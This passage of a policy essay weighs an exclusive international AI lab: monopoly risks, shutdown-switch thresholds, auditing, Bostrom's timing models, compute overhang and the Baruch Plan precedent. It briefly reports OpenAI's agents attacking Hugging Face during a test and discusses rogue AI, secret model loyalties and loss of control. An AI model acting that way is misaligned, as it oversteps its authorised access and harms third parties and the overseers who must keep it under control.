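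How much this helps is uncertain. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*, a newsletter article from July 2026, noted that outsiders did not know how much of the Chinese model Kimi K3's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. Still, a joint lab could make distillation much harder by letting very few people use its models. If it sold access widely, to share the benefits with ordinary people and reduce its advantage over them, distillation would become easy again.

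### One mistaken theory

A lab without rivals could apply one mistaken theory of safety to every dangerous system in the world. Suppose each theory of how to control advanced AI has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If a single lab relies on one theory, there is a 10% chance that all its systems share the flaw. With five labs relying on five unrelated theories, the chance that all five are wrong falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 41%.

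Five labs are safer than one if sound systems can contain a flawed one before it causes a catastrophe; otherwise, the single lab is safer. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, expects sound systems to help, because if several labs shared their progress and one of them produced a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. This seems most plausible for computer attacks, since defenders can often repair software within hours. It is less plausible for an engineered pathogen, because even if a good AI designed a vaccine quickly, people would still have to make and distribute it.

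Rivals may also notice mistakes that a developer misses. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A monopoly removes both incentives.

However, existing developers use similar methods, so five developers do not provide five independent theories. Critics from METR and Redwood, which do not compete with OpenAI, found several of the weaknesses in its internal systems in 2026. The joint lab could invite the same kind of scrutiny. But such critics might become scarce after a few years if the lab were the only place to learn how the most capable systems work. MAGIC would make them scarcer still if its ban on former staff doing similar work also stopped them from becoming auditors.

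Bengio compares an authoritarian regime to a learning program that adopts one explanation of its data and ignores the others, and a democracy to a program that weighs every plausible explanation. Even a lab owned by several democracies would have the same weakness as the regime if one research director decided which theory it tested.

### Fewer ideas

A monopoly could also slow safety research, as Hausenloy and colleagues concede. Suppose there are five unrelated approaches to controlling advanced AI, each with a 20% chance of working. Trying all five gives a 67% chance that at least one works, compared with 20% for trying only one.

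In a single lab, a manager who thought one approach to safety was clearly the best could move everybody onto it, even if the lab had started with several teams. A scientist who disagreed could not take her idea to another lab, as she could now. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed, and letting teams merge if one direction looks especially promising. A single lab could, however, save the effort that companies waste by repeating one another's secret experiments.

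Hausenloy and colleagues' network of fewer than ten labs would preserve some disagreement. The computers could stay in one place, and researchers could use them without moving there. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the network would reduce security and control somewhat. Remote access would also conflict with their wish to keep MAGIC's computers off the internet. Researchers could use private lines instead, but each line would have to be guarded.

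Losing some ideas might be acceptable if the lab slowed capability work at least as much as safety work. But it would be bad if the lab kept building stronger systems while dropping unfashionable research that might have shown how to control them.

### What the safeguards would cost

Most safeguards give somebody outside the lab's management the power to delay its work. Vetoes are the simplest, but members can use them to bargain over unrelated matters. Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies to one run by the United Nations, partly because disagreements in the Security Council could paralyse a UN project. It also worries that any international project would be more bureaucratic than a national one, and that incompetence could itself lead to AI taking over.

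Shutdown switches work faster than votes. A treaty has to specify how many leaders must act together to trigger a shutdown. Suppose nine leaders each have a switch. Each leader has an independent 2% chance per year of using it without good reason, and an independent 50% chance of using it in time in a real emergency.

| Leaders needed to halt the lab | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of a halt in an emergency |
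|---|---|---|
| One | 16.6% | 99.8% |
| Two | 1.3% | 98.0% |
| Three | 0.06% | 91.0% |
| Six | Almost none | 25.4% |

With these invented numbers, requiring two or three leaders to agree works well. Requiring a two-thirds majority of six would make the switches nearly useless, because the lab would usually keep running through an emergency. Real leaders would not act independently. Several allies might react to the same false report, or all might stay silent because the strongest member told them to.

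A hacker who gained control of enough switches could stop the lab while a secret project caught up. The switches would also have no effect on a copy of a model that somebody had already taken elsewhere. As a last resort, a state could destroy the lab's data centre by force, which would not require the lab's cooperation. Building the data centre far from cities would reduce the number of deaths, but the attack could still start a war.

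Separating the lab from its regulator guards against another danger, that scientists will approve their own work. CIGI's scheme has a separate agency but assigns nobody to inspect the lab. Hastings-Woodhouse describes several ways to fill such a gap, though she is discussing a project run by the American government and takes no position on whether it should exist. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over new training runs and what existing models may do. One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage, and another would be responsible for reducing it. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause.

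She would also require the lab's technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and after each set increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. In 2025 OpenAI's rules required tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A lab that raised effective compute a hundredfold would pass six of OpenAI's checkpoints but only two of Google DeepMind's. If each review took a month, the stricter rule would add four months. That delay would be a small drawback for a lab without rivals, but a much larger one if a secret competitor were close behind.

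A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent messages. In its first year, it cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants scientists to have a formal way to dissent, with a representative who can speak for them anonymously and a duty to resolve complaints as well as record them. These measures might have helped OpenAI's early warnings reach the right people in 2026, but they would have done less to help staff understand what the first signs meant.

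Outside auditors have fewer reasons to overlook a problem, but they make the lab somewhat less secure because they need access to the secrets that thieves want. The lab could limit what each auditor sees, but strict limits can leave the most important questions unanswered, as they did in the investigation of the July attack. A joint lab would have to let at least some auditors see everything and watch them as closely as it watches its own scientists.

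In 2023, Bengio proposed a network of non-profit labs in several democracies instead of a single lab. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the labs. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power. The labs would develop AI to defend against rogue AI, share their progress with one another but not with the public, and follow rules against using AI for military or economic dominance. If one country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of comparable power.

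A network of labs would be a good way to limit the concentration of power and preserve different ideas, but it would do much less to prevent theft. If the labs share everything, a spy needs to get into only one of them and will choose the one with the weakest security. If each of five labs had a 10% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 41%, the same as for the five companies. The network would also need clear rules on who may train what, because five labs training similar dangerous systems would multiply the risk of an accident.

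Another option is to give the single lab as little to do as possible. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could carry out only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Governments could also forbid the lab to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly's leaders can abandon a policy they no longer like without losing customers to a rival. Sharing models would also break CIGI's rule that third-tier systems stay inside the lab, unless the shared models were weak enough to fall into a lower tier.

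### Compared with the alternatives

These dangers remain if companies keep training the most capable models. Only a few organizations control advanced AI already, and Belfield says his allied partnership would reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. A company's managers, whom citizens cannot vote out, could also give a model a secret loyalty. If one company's AI began to improve itself quickly, that company could get far ahead of the others and gain a monopoly that governments had not designed through a treaty.

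Competition also tempts developers to be careless, and the least careful may set the level of risk for everyone. Transformer argues that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones and that their habit of releasing model weights could spread dangerous abilities widely. The joint lab would at least not release third-tier weights. But when there are several companies, a person who discovers wrongdoing at one can get a job at another, and that advantage is hard to reproduce by treaty.

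A single national project combines most of the disadvantages, because it concentrates power in one government, has no rivals at home to expose its mistakes, and still has a rival abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says an American project would have to avoid loss of control and authoritarian power grabs, among other things, and argues that some of the project's difficulties make the attempt unacceptably dangerous. A joint lab would spread control among more governments, but it would make decisions more slowly and give more people access to secrets. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a joint lab could make AI development more democratic, though that depends on the members having real power over the lab.

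Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than how well they are run. A well-regulated group of companies would be better than a secretive monopoly, and an accountable lab would be better than companies that ignored their regulators. This is sensible, but a government may have to choose between a single lab and several companies before it knows how well either would be run.

The choice then depends partly on how the two worst outcomes compare. Suppose a joint lab lowers the chance of losing control of AI by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by *b* points. If the dictatorship would be *w* times as bad as losing control, the lab is worth having when *a* is greater than *w* × *b*. For example, suppose the lab cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 6% and raised the risk of dictatorship by five points. It would be worth having if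 a dictatorship were half as bad as losing control, since 4 is more than 2.5, but not if the two were equally bad. If the risk of losing control had been only 4% and the lab cut it by the same proportion, the reduction would be 1.6 points, and the lab would not be worth having in either case.

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They also expect a Western merger to reduce that risk very little, partly because of how China would react. Someone who thought the risk was higher, and expected China to join, could accept all their claims about power and still prefer a joint lab.

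## What would be lost by waiting, and could waiting add to the danger?

While the joint lab's members wait for better methods of control, everyone goes without the systems they have forbidden and any medicines, income or protection those systems might have provided. Cass-Beggs and colleagues support the restriction, but they too expect advanced AI to speed up science, help cure diseases and reduce poverty. Supporters and opponents therefore disagree less about whether there would be benefits than about how large they would be, how soon they would arrive and how much the delay would improve safety.

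### What a year's delay would cost

The largest estimated loss from waiting is in health. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 more years.

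The number of deaths is well established, but any estimate of how many superintelligence would prevent is a guess. Much of medical AI could also continue under the restriction, since most proposals allow narrow systems such as those that read scans. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need long clinical trials. If trials are the bottleneck, a year without the strongest models might delay cures by less than a year, because doctors would still have a backlog of drugs to test.

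Estimates of the economic gains are even less certain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) says that AI will almost certainly raise growth, but that some economists expect a modest effect while others want governments to prepare for far-reaching automation within a decade. If the forbidden systems would have added one percentage point a year to the growth of a $100 trillion world economy, a year's delay would leave output about $1 trillion a year lower from then on. With a tenth of a point, the loss would be $100 billion a year.

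A delay could also leave people with weaker defences against dangerous AI that already exists, including models whose weights anyone can download. More advanced AI might find software flaws before attackers do, or design vaccines faster. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues doubt that defences will always keep pace with new ways to attack, so a stronger model helps defenders only if attackers don't get it too.

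Finally, safety researchers would lose the chance to study the systems that matter most. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could test the real thing and use it in their work. In most of his scenarios, research removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. After that, it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and 25% over the following year. At those rates, the risk would fall by almost half in 16 months. Without the system, the same reduction would take between six and 13 years. These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured.

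Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. CIGI's top tier would stop the joint lab before it built the system, and so would give up the windfall. But Bostrom's model counts only the risk of launching the system, as if people could build and study it safely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so that assumption is doubtful even for weaker systems.

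### When waiting pays

Suppose that building a system now has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that destroys all its benefits. After a year of safety research the chance would be *q*, but the delay would cost a fraction *d* of the benefits. Waiting pays when

(1 − q)(1 − d) > 1 − p.

The left-hand side is the expected value of building in a year, and the right-hand side is the expected value of building now, both as shares of the full benefits. In an invented example, the risk today is 10% and a year's delay loses 2% of the benefits. If research cuts the risk to 7%, waiting is worth 0.93 × 0.98, or 91.1%, which is more than the 90% from building now. If research cuts the risk only to 9%, waiting is worth 89.2%, so building now is better. The two options are equal when the risk falls to about 8.2%. As a rule of thumb, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by at least about as many percentage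 points as the delay loses in benefits.

The loss from delay depends on whose benefits count. For people alive today, the loss from a one-year delay is roughly the share of them who die during that year. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and a constant death rate, which gives a higher figure of 2.5% a year. This overstates deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are still far from old age.

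| What a year's delay costs | Share of benefits lost | Waiting pays if a 10% risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the constant rate Bostrom assumes | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Deaths at today's actual rate | 0.76% | 9.3% |
| An invented 0.1% risk that something else ends civilisation | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| One year of a million-year future | 0.0001% | Just under 10% |

At today's death rate, waiting would be worthwhile even if research cut the risk only from 10% to 9%. Someone who also cares about people in the distant future should accept a year's delay for almost any reduction in risk, unless other dangers are building up meanwhile. Binder (2021) weighed those other dangers against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that selfish actors who valued their own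 survival should accept a higher risk.

### How long to wait

Bostrom extends the calculation to any length of delay. If the risk today is p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is one or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

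| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays mostly come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon finishes the work and very slow research gives little reason to wait. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only in unusual cases. But a pessimist might assume a 50% risk and moderate progress, which imply a wait of more than nine years. Scher and colleagues, who are more pessimistic than Bostrom, think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

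The shorter waits are also sensitive to the assumptions. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, Bostrom's answer rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, then rises to 1.1 years if people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The death rate matters even more. Replacing his 2.5% with 0.8% to 0.9%, about what today's population would experience over the next decade, lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly ten years.

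With a fixed waiting time, the lab also can't act on what researchers learn along the way. In another version of Bostrom's model, the lab runs safety tests as it works and launches sooner if the system passes, later if it fails. This version is closer to CIGI's scheme, in which a system moves to a lower tier when the evidence improves.

If the lab decides one year at a time whether to wait, it could build too soon. Suppose the risk falls from 10% to 9% in the first year and to 4% in the second, and each year of waiting loses 2% of the benefits. Waiting one year lowers the expected benefits from 90% to 89.2% of their full value, but waiting two years raises them to 92.2% (0.96 × 0.98²). Deciding each year could also lead to endless delay. Bostrom worries about this particularly with an international body that has broad discretion over timing, because each new group of officials might find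 its own reasons to put off the launch.

### What the disputants value differently

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise the life expectancy of people alive today at any risk of extinction below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with the 40 they would otherwise have.

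In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that this leaves out most of what people care about. Many want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and he suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. Whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, unlike a patient who decides whether to have an operation. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

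Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. In the online discussion, he said he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one. Haggstrom anticipated this defence and called it a form of deniability, because policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions.

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had put the living first, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might now be extinct. Another replied that most people do put the living first, judging by how few children they have and how little they do about the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also disputes that the risk of extinction should override the ordinary harms of delay.

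People's behaviour is good evidence that they care more about their parents than about strangers in the year 3000, but weaker evidence that they would risk everyone's lives to live longer themselves. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, although many would judge the two very differently.

Bostrom notes that, among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. If the council set one date for everyone, some people would die waiting for a treatment, and others would face a danger sooner than they wanted.

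### Could a pause lead to a sudden jump?

The formula assumes that a year of waiting makes the system safer and changes nothing else. But chips and algorithms may keep improving while training is limited. This would create an overhang of unused computing power and know-how, which would allow a sudden jump in capability once the limit was lifted.

Suppose that without the restriction, the computation used in the largest training runs would grow fivefold each year and algorithms would become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow fifteenfold a year, or 225-fold in two years. If the restriction froze the size of the largest run for two years without slowing chips or research, and then ended overnight, a lab could make the whole 225-fold jump at once. It would be using 25 times as much computation, about the difference between GPT-4 and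 Grok 4, with algorithms nine times as efficient.

*Pause For Thought*, a blog post on the debate over pausing AI, argues that a six-month pause would slow algorithms only slightly and hardware not at all. This is plausible, since factories would already have orders to fill. A treaty lasting years would probably slow both more. Chip makers would sell fewer chips for training, although demand for chips to run existing models could keep many factories busy. Researchers would also learn less without large experiments, and Scher and colleagues would forbid some research. If the computation available for a training run grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and efficiency 1.7-fold instead of threefold, the possible jump after two years would be about 18-fold.

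Even a lab with all the necessary chips might not be able to use them well straight away. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* observes that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. A pause would also reduce the revenue and investment that pay for larger runs. After a two-year pause, a lab could quickly catch up with where it would have been, or it could resume progress at the old rate, so that everything came two years later without a jump. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these two extremes.

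*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found none. A comment on that post discusses a possible exception, the growth of the American navy between the world wars, but the same data showed no clear overhang for the other great powers. AI Impacts doubts that a good historical comparison exists, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring.

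An overhang becomes dangerous if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. To avoid a sudden end, AI Impacts suggests raising the limit gradually, or replacing it with safety audits of each run. If the joint lab doubled effective compute at each step and then tested for three months, it would take eight steps, or two years, to use up a 225-fold overhang. But the better algorithms and spare chips would also help a secret project, so a gradual restart depends on continued enforcement outside the lab.

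### Would restraint favour less careful developers?

Slowing down is easiest for a developer that is ahead. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes dropping out of the race from "burning a lead", in which a developer spends its advantage on safety without falling behind. Bostrom likes burning a lead because it requires no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are now only months apart, so this would give them little extra time for safety work.

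The formula can also include the danger of being overtaken. Suppose again that the risk is 10% today and would fall to 7% after a year's delay, which would lose 2% of the benefits. If a careless rival built the system first during that year, the risk would be 25%. Waiting is a mistake if the chance of this is more than about 6.5%, because the average risk then exceeds the break-even point of 8.2%. A restriction on the joint lab alone could therefore increase the danger even if every year of research made the lab's own system safer.

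*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. If this is right, American restraint is less risky than it looks. But Scher and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies were about six months behind American ones, so a Chinese company could overtake an American one that stopped for a year, even if it were not racing.

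Restraint could also move the work to places with less oversight. Bostrom mentions secret programmes, uncooperative states, and pauses that exempt national security, which would push AI development into the military. CIGI's plan, as written, has no such exemption, because it applies to governments as well as companies.

Carlsmith concludes that governments should prepare to slow AI down if safety requires it, but he accepts that the available ways of slowing it might sometimes be worse than continuing with some remaining risk. He is particularly worried that they could give authoritarian states an advantage and concentrate power. How much a pause would help depends on how many of the leading developers it covered.

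### Encouraging helpful AI in the meantime

Less would be lost if a restriction delayed only the dangerous systems. Forethought would limit the joint project's monopoly to those systems, and it also wants governments to encourage AI that helps people manage the risks.

Besides forecasting and policy analysis, such AI could help people reason through ethical problems or quickly teach officials about a new technology. Forethought suggests calling these abilities "artificial wisdom". It hopes narrow systems will become far better than people at these tasks, as chess programs are at chess, before anyone builds a more general or more dangerous system.

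Governments could pay for this work through grants and prizes, or build the systems inside the international project. They could also use an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. For example, they might offer a set amount for access to the first system to reach a given forecasting accuracy. Companies would bear the cost of failed attempts but know that a successful system had a buyer. The test would have to be hard to game, or a developer could train a model to score well without making it useful to a minister.

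Forethought also thinks it could be good for rivals to have some of these systems. An AI that helped the United States and China find a mutually beneficial treaty would be useful to each even if the other had it too. Companies would accept such a restriction more readily than a blanket ban, because they could still do advanced research and make a profit.

Forethought's proposal would reduce what is lost by waiting, but a model trained for forecasting, like one trained for programming, could turn out to be good at AI research too. The proposal is more convincing for specialised tools than for large general models, and Forethought describes it as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are.

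### Compensating states that forgo their own projects

States that give up their own advanced AI will want something in return. Dennis and colleagues describe three ways to share AI's benefits internationally: providing resources such as chips and data, giving access to AI systems, and sharing the money made from AI. Governments could make any of these benefits conditional on following safety rules, so a state that broke the agreement would lose its share.

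Each option has a drawback for an exclusive lab. Sharing chips could help a state train the systems it had promised not to build, and CIGI's rule would keep third-tier models inside the lab. Money is safer, but it would not enable a country to develop its own technology, which Dennis and colleagues identify as one of the main reasons for sharing. They also warn that powerful states could threaten to withhold benefits to force weaker ones into policies unrelated to safety.

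Access to AI might do little for people who aren't online. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting immediately with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and on current trends about 590 million still will in 2030. Cheap, permitted systems could help some of them while the joint lab waited to train more capable ones.

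Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour large commitments if they make them before anyone knows who will get rich. Their example is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to donate all its profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned, so the company might owe nothing for years.

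If control remained unproven and the joint lab had to hold back, it would have few profits to share just when its members were giving up the most. Members would then have to pay the compensation from their own budgets or from a levy on the AI that companies could still sell. A levy could raise money sooner than a windfall, but much of the money would come from American and Chinese companies, and their governments would have to agree.

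## Would rival states and companies accept it?

The closest precedent for an exclusive joint lab is the United States' 1946 proposal to give one international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and an arms race followed. Many of the issues that divided the two countries then would also divide the United States and China in talks over a joint AI lab.

### A monopoly on dangerous nuclear work

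The plan came from a group of American experts led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the atomic bomb. The experts advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so the plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons from the episode for technologies such as AI. They explain that under the plan, a UN authority would have owned and operated all uranium mining and refining, run its own reactors, and researched both peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy. States would have closed their dangerous facilities but kept safer ones, such as power stations, under licence. This division resembles CIGI's second and third tiers.

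The experts rejected a simpler treaty in which states would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, gives their reasons. Much of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for a power station, so inspectors would have had to judge a country's intentions. The inspectors would also have had to be leading scientists, few of whom would want to work as police. Any state that suspected its rivals of cheating would have had a reason to start its own secret programme.

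A monopoly would have made violations obvious, because a country caught running its own uranium mine would have broken the rules whatever it wanted the uranium for. Other states would also have had time to respond before it could build a bomb. An exclusive AI lab would have the same advantage, since inspectors would only have to look for large training runs outside it.

However, the line between safe and dangerous work was based on a technical mistake. The experts believed the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it permitted a model that somebody could later fine-tune to be dangerous.

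### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch opened by telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the experts, and his version differed from theirs in several ways.

Baruch left uranium mining in private or national hands, under the authority's supervision. Mining companies had lobbied him for this, and one executive had warned that an international operator would upset wages and be very hard to manage. Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could have included an atomic attack, and he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to escape punishment.

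The veto became one of the main disputes, although critics at the time thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed. The same is true of the vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement. Removing them would make it easier to condemn the United States or China, but it would not make attacking either country any safer.

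### Which should come first, disarmament or control?

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, the Security Council veto would remain, and a committee would work out how to check compliance.

The United States wanted the opposite order, with safeguards working before it gave up its bombs. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and then take over dangerous facilities in stages. In the meantime, the Americans could keep making bombs, and they never named a date for stopping.

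Each plan set out its steps in an order that favoured the country proposing it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and its laboratories while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

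An AI treaty would face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues propose that every state register its large groups of chips within 120 days. China would then reveal how many chips it had made or smuggled in, information the United States wants, while American companies still had the best models. It might be fairer for those companies to transfer their most dangerous models to the joint lab in stages as China registered its chips.

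In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Some Americans had wanted to impose the plan by force. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to bomb Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow did not accept the plan. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

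Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. But this is a single case, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

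It is encouraging that the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy became official American policy at all. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments will consider radical ideas when a technology is alarming enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But they warn that such support can be shallow and vanish quickly.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Few suppliers can provide the advanced chips that AI depends on, just as few could provide the uranium that nuclear energy depended on in 1946. Both technologies are useful as well as dangerous, so governments do not want to ban them altogether. However, such scarcity may not last. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it, and China is developing its own chip industry.

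AI would in several respects be harder than nuclear energy to put under international control. Governments ran the nuclear programmes of the 1940s, and nuclear energy had little commercial value, yet mining companies still persuaded Baruch to change the plan. Private companies build the leading AI models, and businesses around the world already use them. Any treaty that took work away from the developers would meet much stronger lobbying.

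Theft would also be more damaging for AI than for nuclear weapons. Many Americans in 1946 believed in a single "atomic secret" that would allow the Soviet Union to build a bomb, although scientists kept explaining that a bomb also required factories, money and skilled people. Model weights are much closer to the secret the public imagined, because a thief who has them needs only enough chips to run the model.

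Governments also don't agree on what makes an AI model dangerous. After Hiroshima, the danger of an atomic bomb was clear without further tests. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of an AI accident is more subtle and depends more on theory. They add that additional nuclear weapons are worth less once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which a country has enough, so governments have a stronger reason to keep developing it.

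Two differences from the 1946 negotiations over nuclear weapons are more encouraging. The United States and China know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then. Neither country has a monopoly on advanced AI, whereas the United States had one on nuclear weapons. Chinese AI companies are not far behind American ones, although China has much less computing capacity. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power might have helped the negotiators of 1946 find a balanced deal.

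### What each side would give up

The United States would give up its lead and share control of the most capable models with its main rival. In return, it would no longer have to fear China overtaking it, and both countries would be less likely to lose control of an AI system. American officials value this lead highly. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Many American officials in 1946 thought of the atomic bomb similarly, as "the winning weapon".

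China would give up its chance to win the AI race but gain a share in models it cannot yet build. It might therefore prefer a joint lab to a simple halt, which would leave American companies with the best existing models. It would probably most fear an agreement that opened its data centres to foreign inspectors and then collapsed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief would give it less reason to accept a deal than if it expected to lose.

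Export controls on chips make a bargain harder to reach. China wants the United States to stop adding them, so Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for cooperation on safety. But they would also be one of the main ways to enforce the joint lab's monopoly. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that the two countries discuss chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere. That may work for talks about safety in general, but a treaty on a joint lab would have to deal with chips.

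Most other states would give up little, since they cannot train the most capable models. They would gain some influence over a technology that could harm them, but they might become permanently dependent on a lab run by others. They already depend on American decisions. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

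A few smaller states, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, have bargaining power because the world depends on them for advanced chips. In December 1945, the United States discussed atomic energy with the Soviet Union and Britain but left out France, which offended an ally for little benefit. A private deal between the United States and China could offend allies in a similar way.

The leading companies would lose the right to train their most valuable future products. Some might become contractors to the joint lab, and rivals could no longer force any of them to hurry. A company that expects to win the race would want a lot of money in exchange, while one that expects to lose might be glad to see the race end, especially if it could keep selling permitted models.

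### Joining depends on trust

A state could prefer a joint lab to a race and still refuse to join, because it would be in a weak position if it stopped and its rival did not. Suppose two states each choose whether to join and obey the rules or to keep racing. These invented numbers show how good each outcome is for a state:

| The state's choice | Rival obeys the rules | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
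| Join and obey | 10 | 0 |
| Keep racing | 8 | 4 |

Suppose joining is worth 10 to a state if its rival obeys the agreement and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 8 if the rival obeys and 4 if it doesn't. If the state thinks its rival will obey with probability q, joining is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), so joining is better only when q is more than two-thirds. Two governments that both want the agreement could therefore end up racing because each is only 60% sure the other will obey.

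Adding members makes states less willing to join if one cheat is enough to ruin the agreement. Suppose a state would join if it were 80% sure that its only rival would obey, but not if it were only 64% sure. With two such rivals deciding independently, the chance that both obey is 64%, so the state would stay out.

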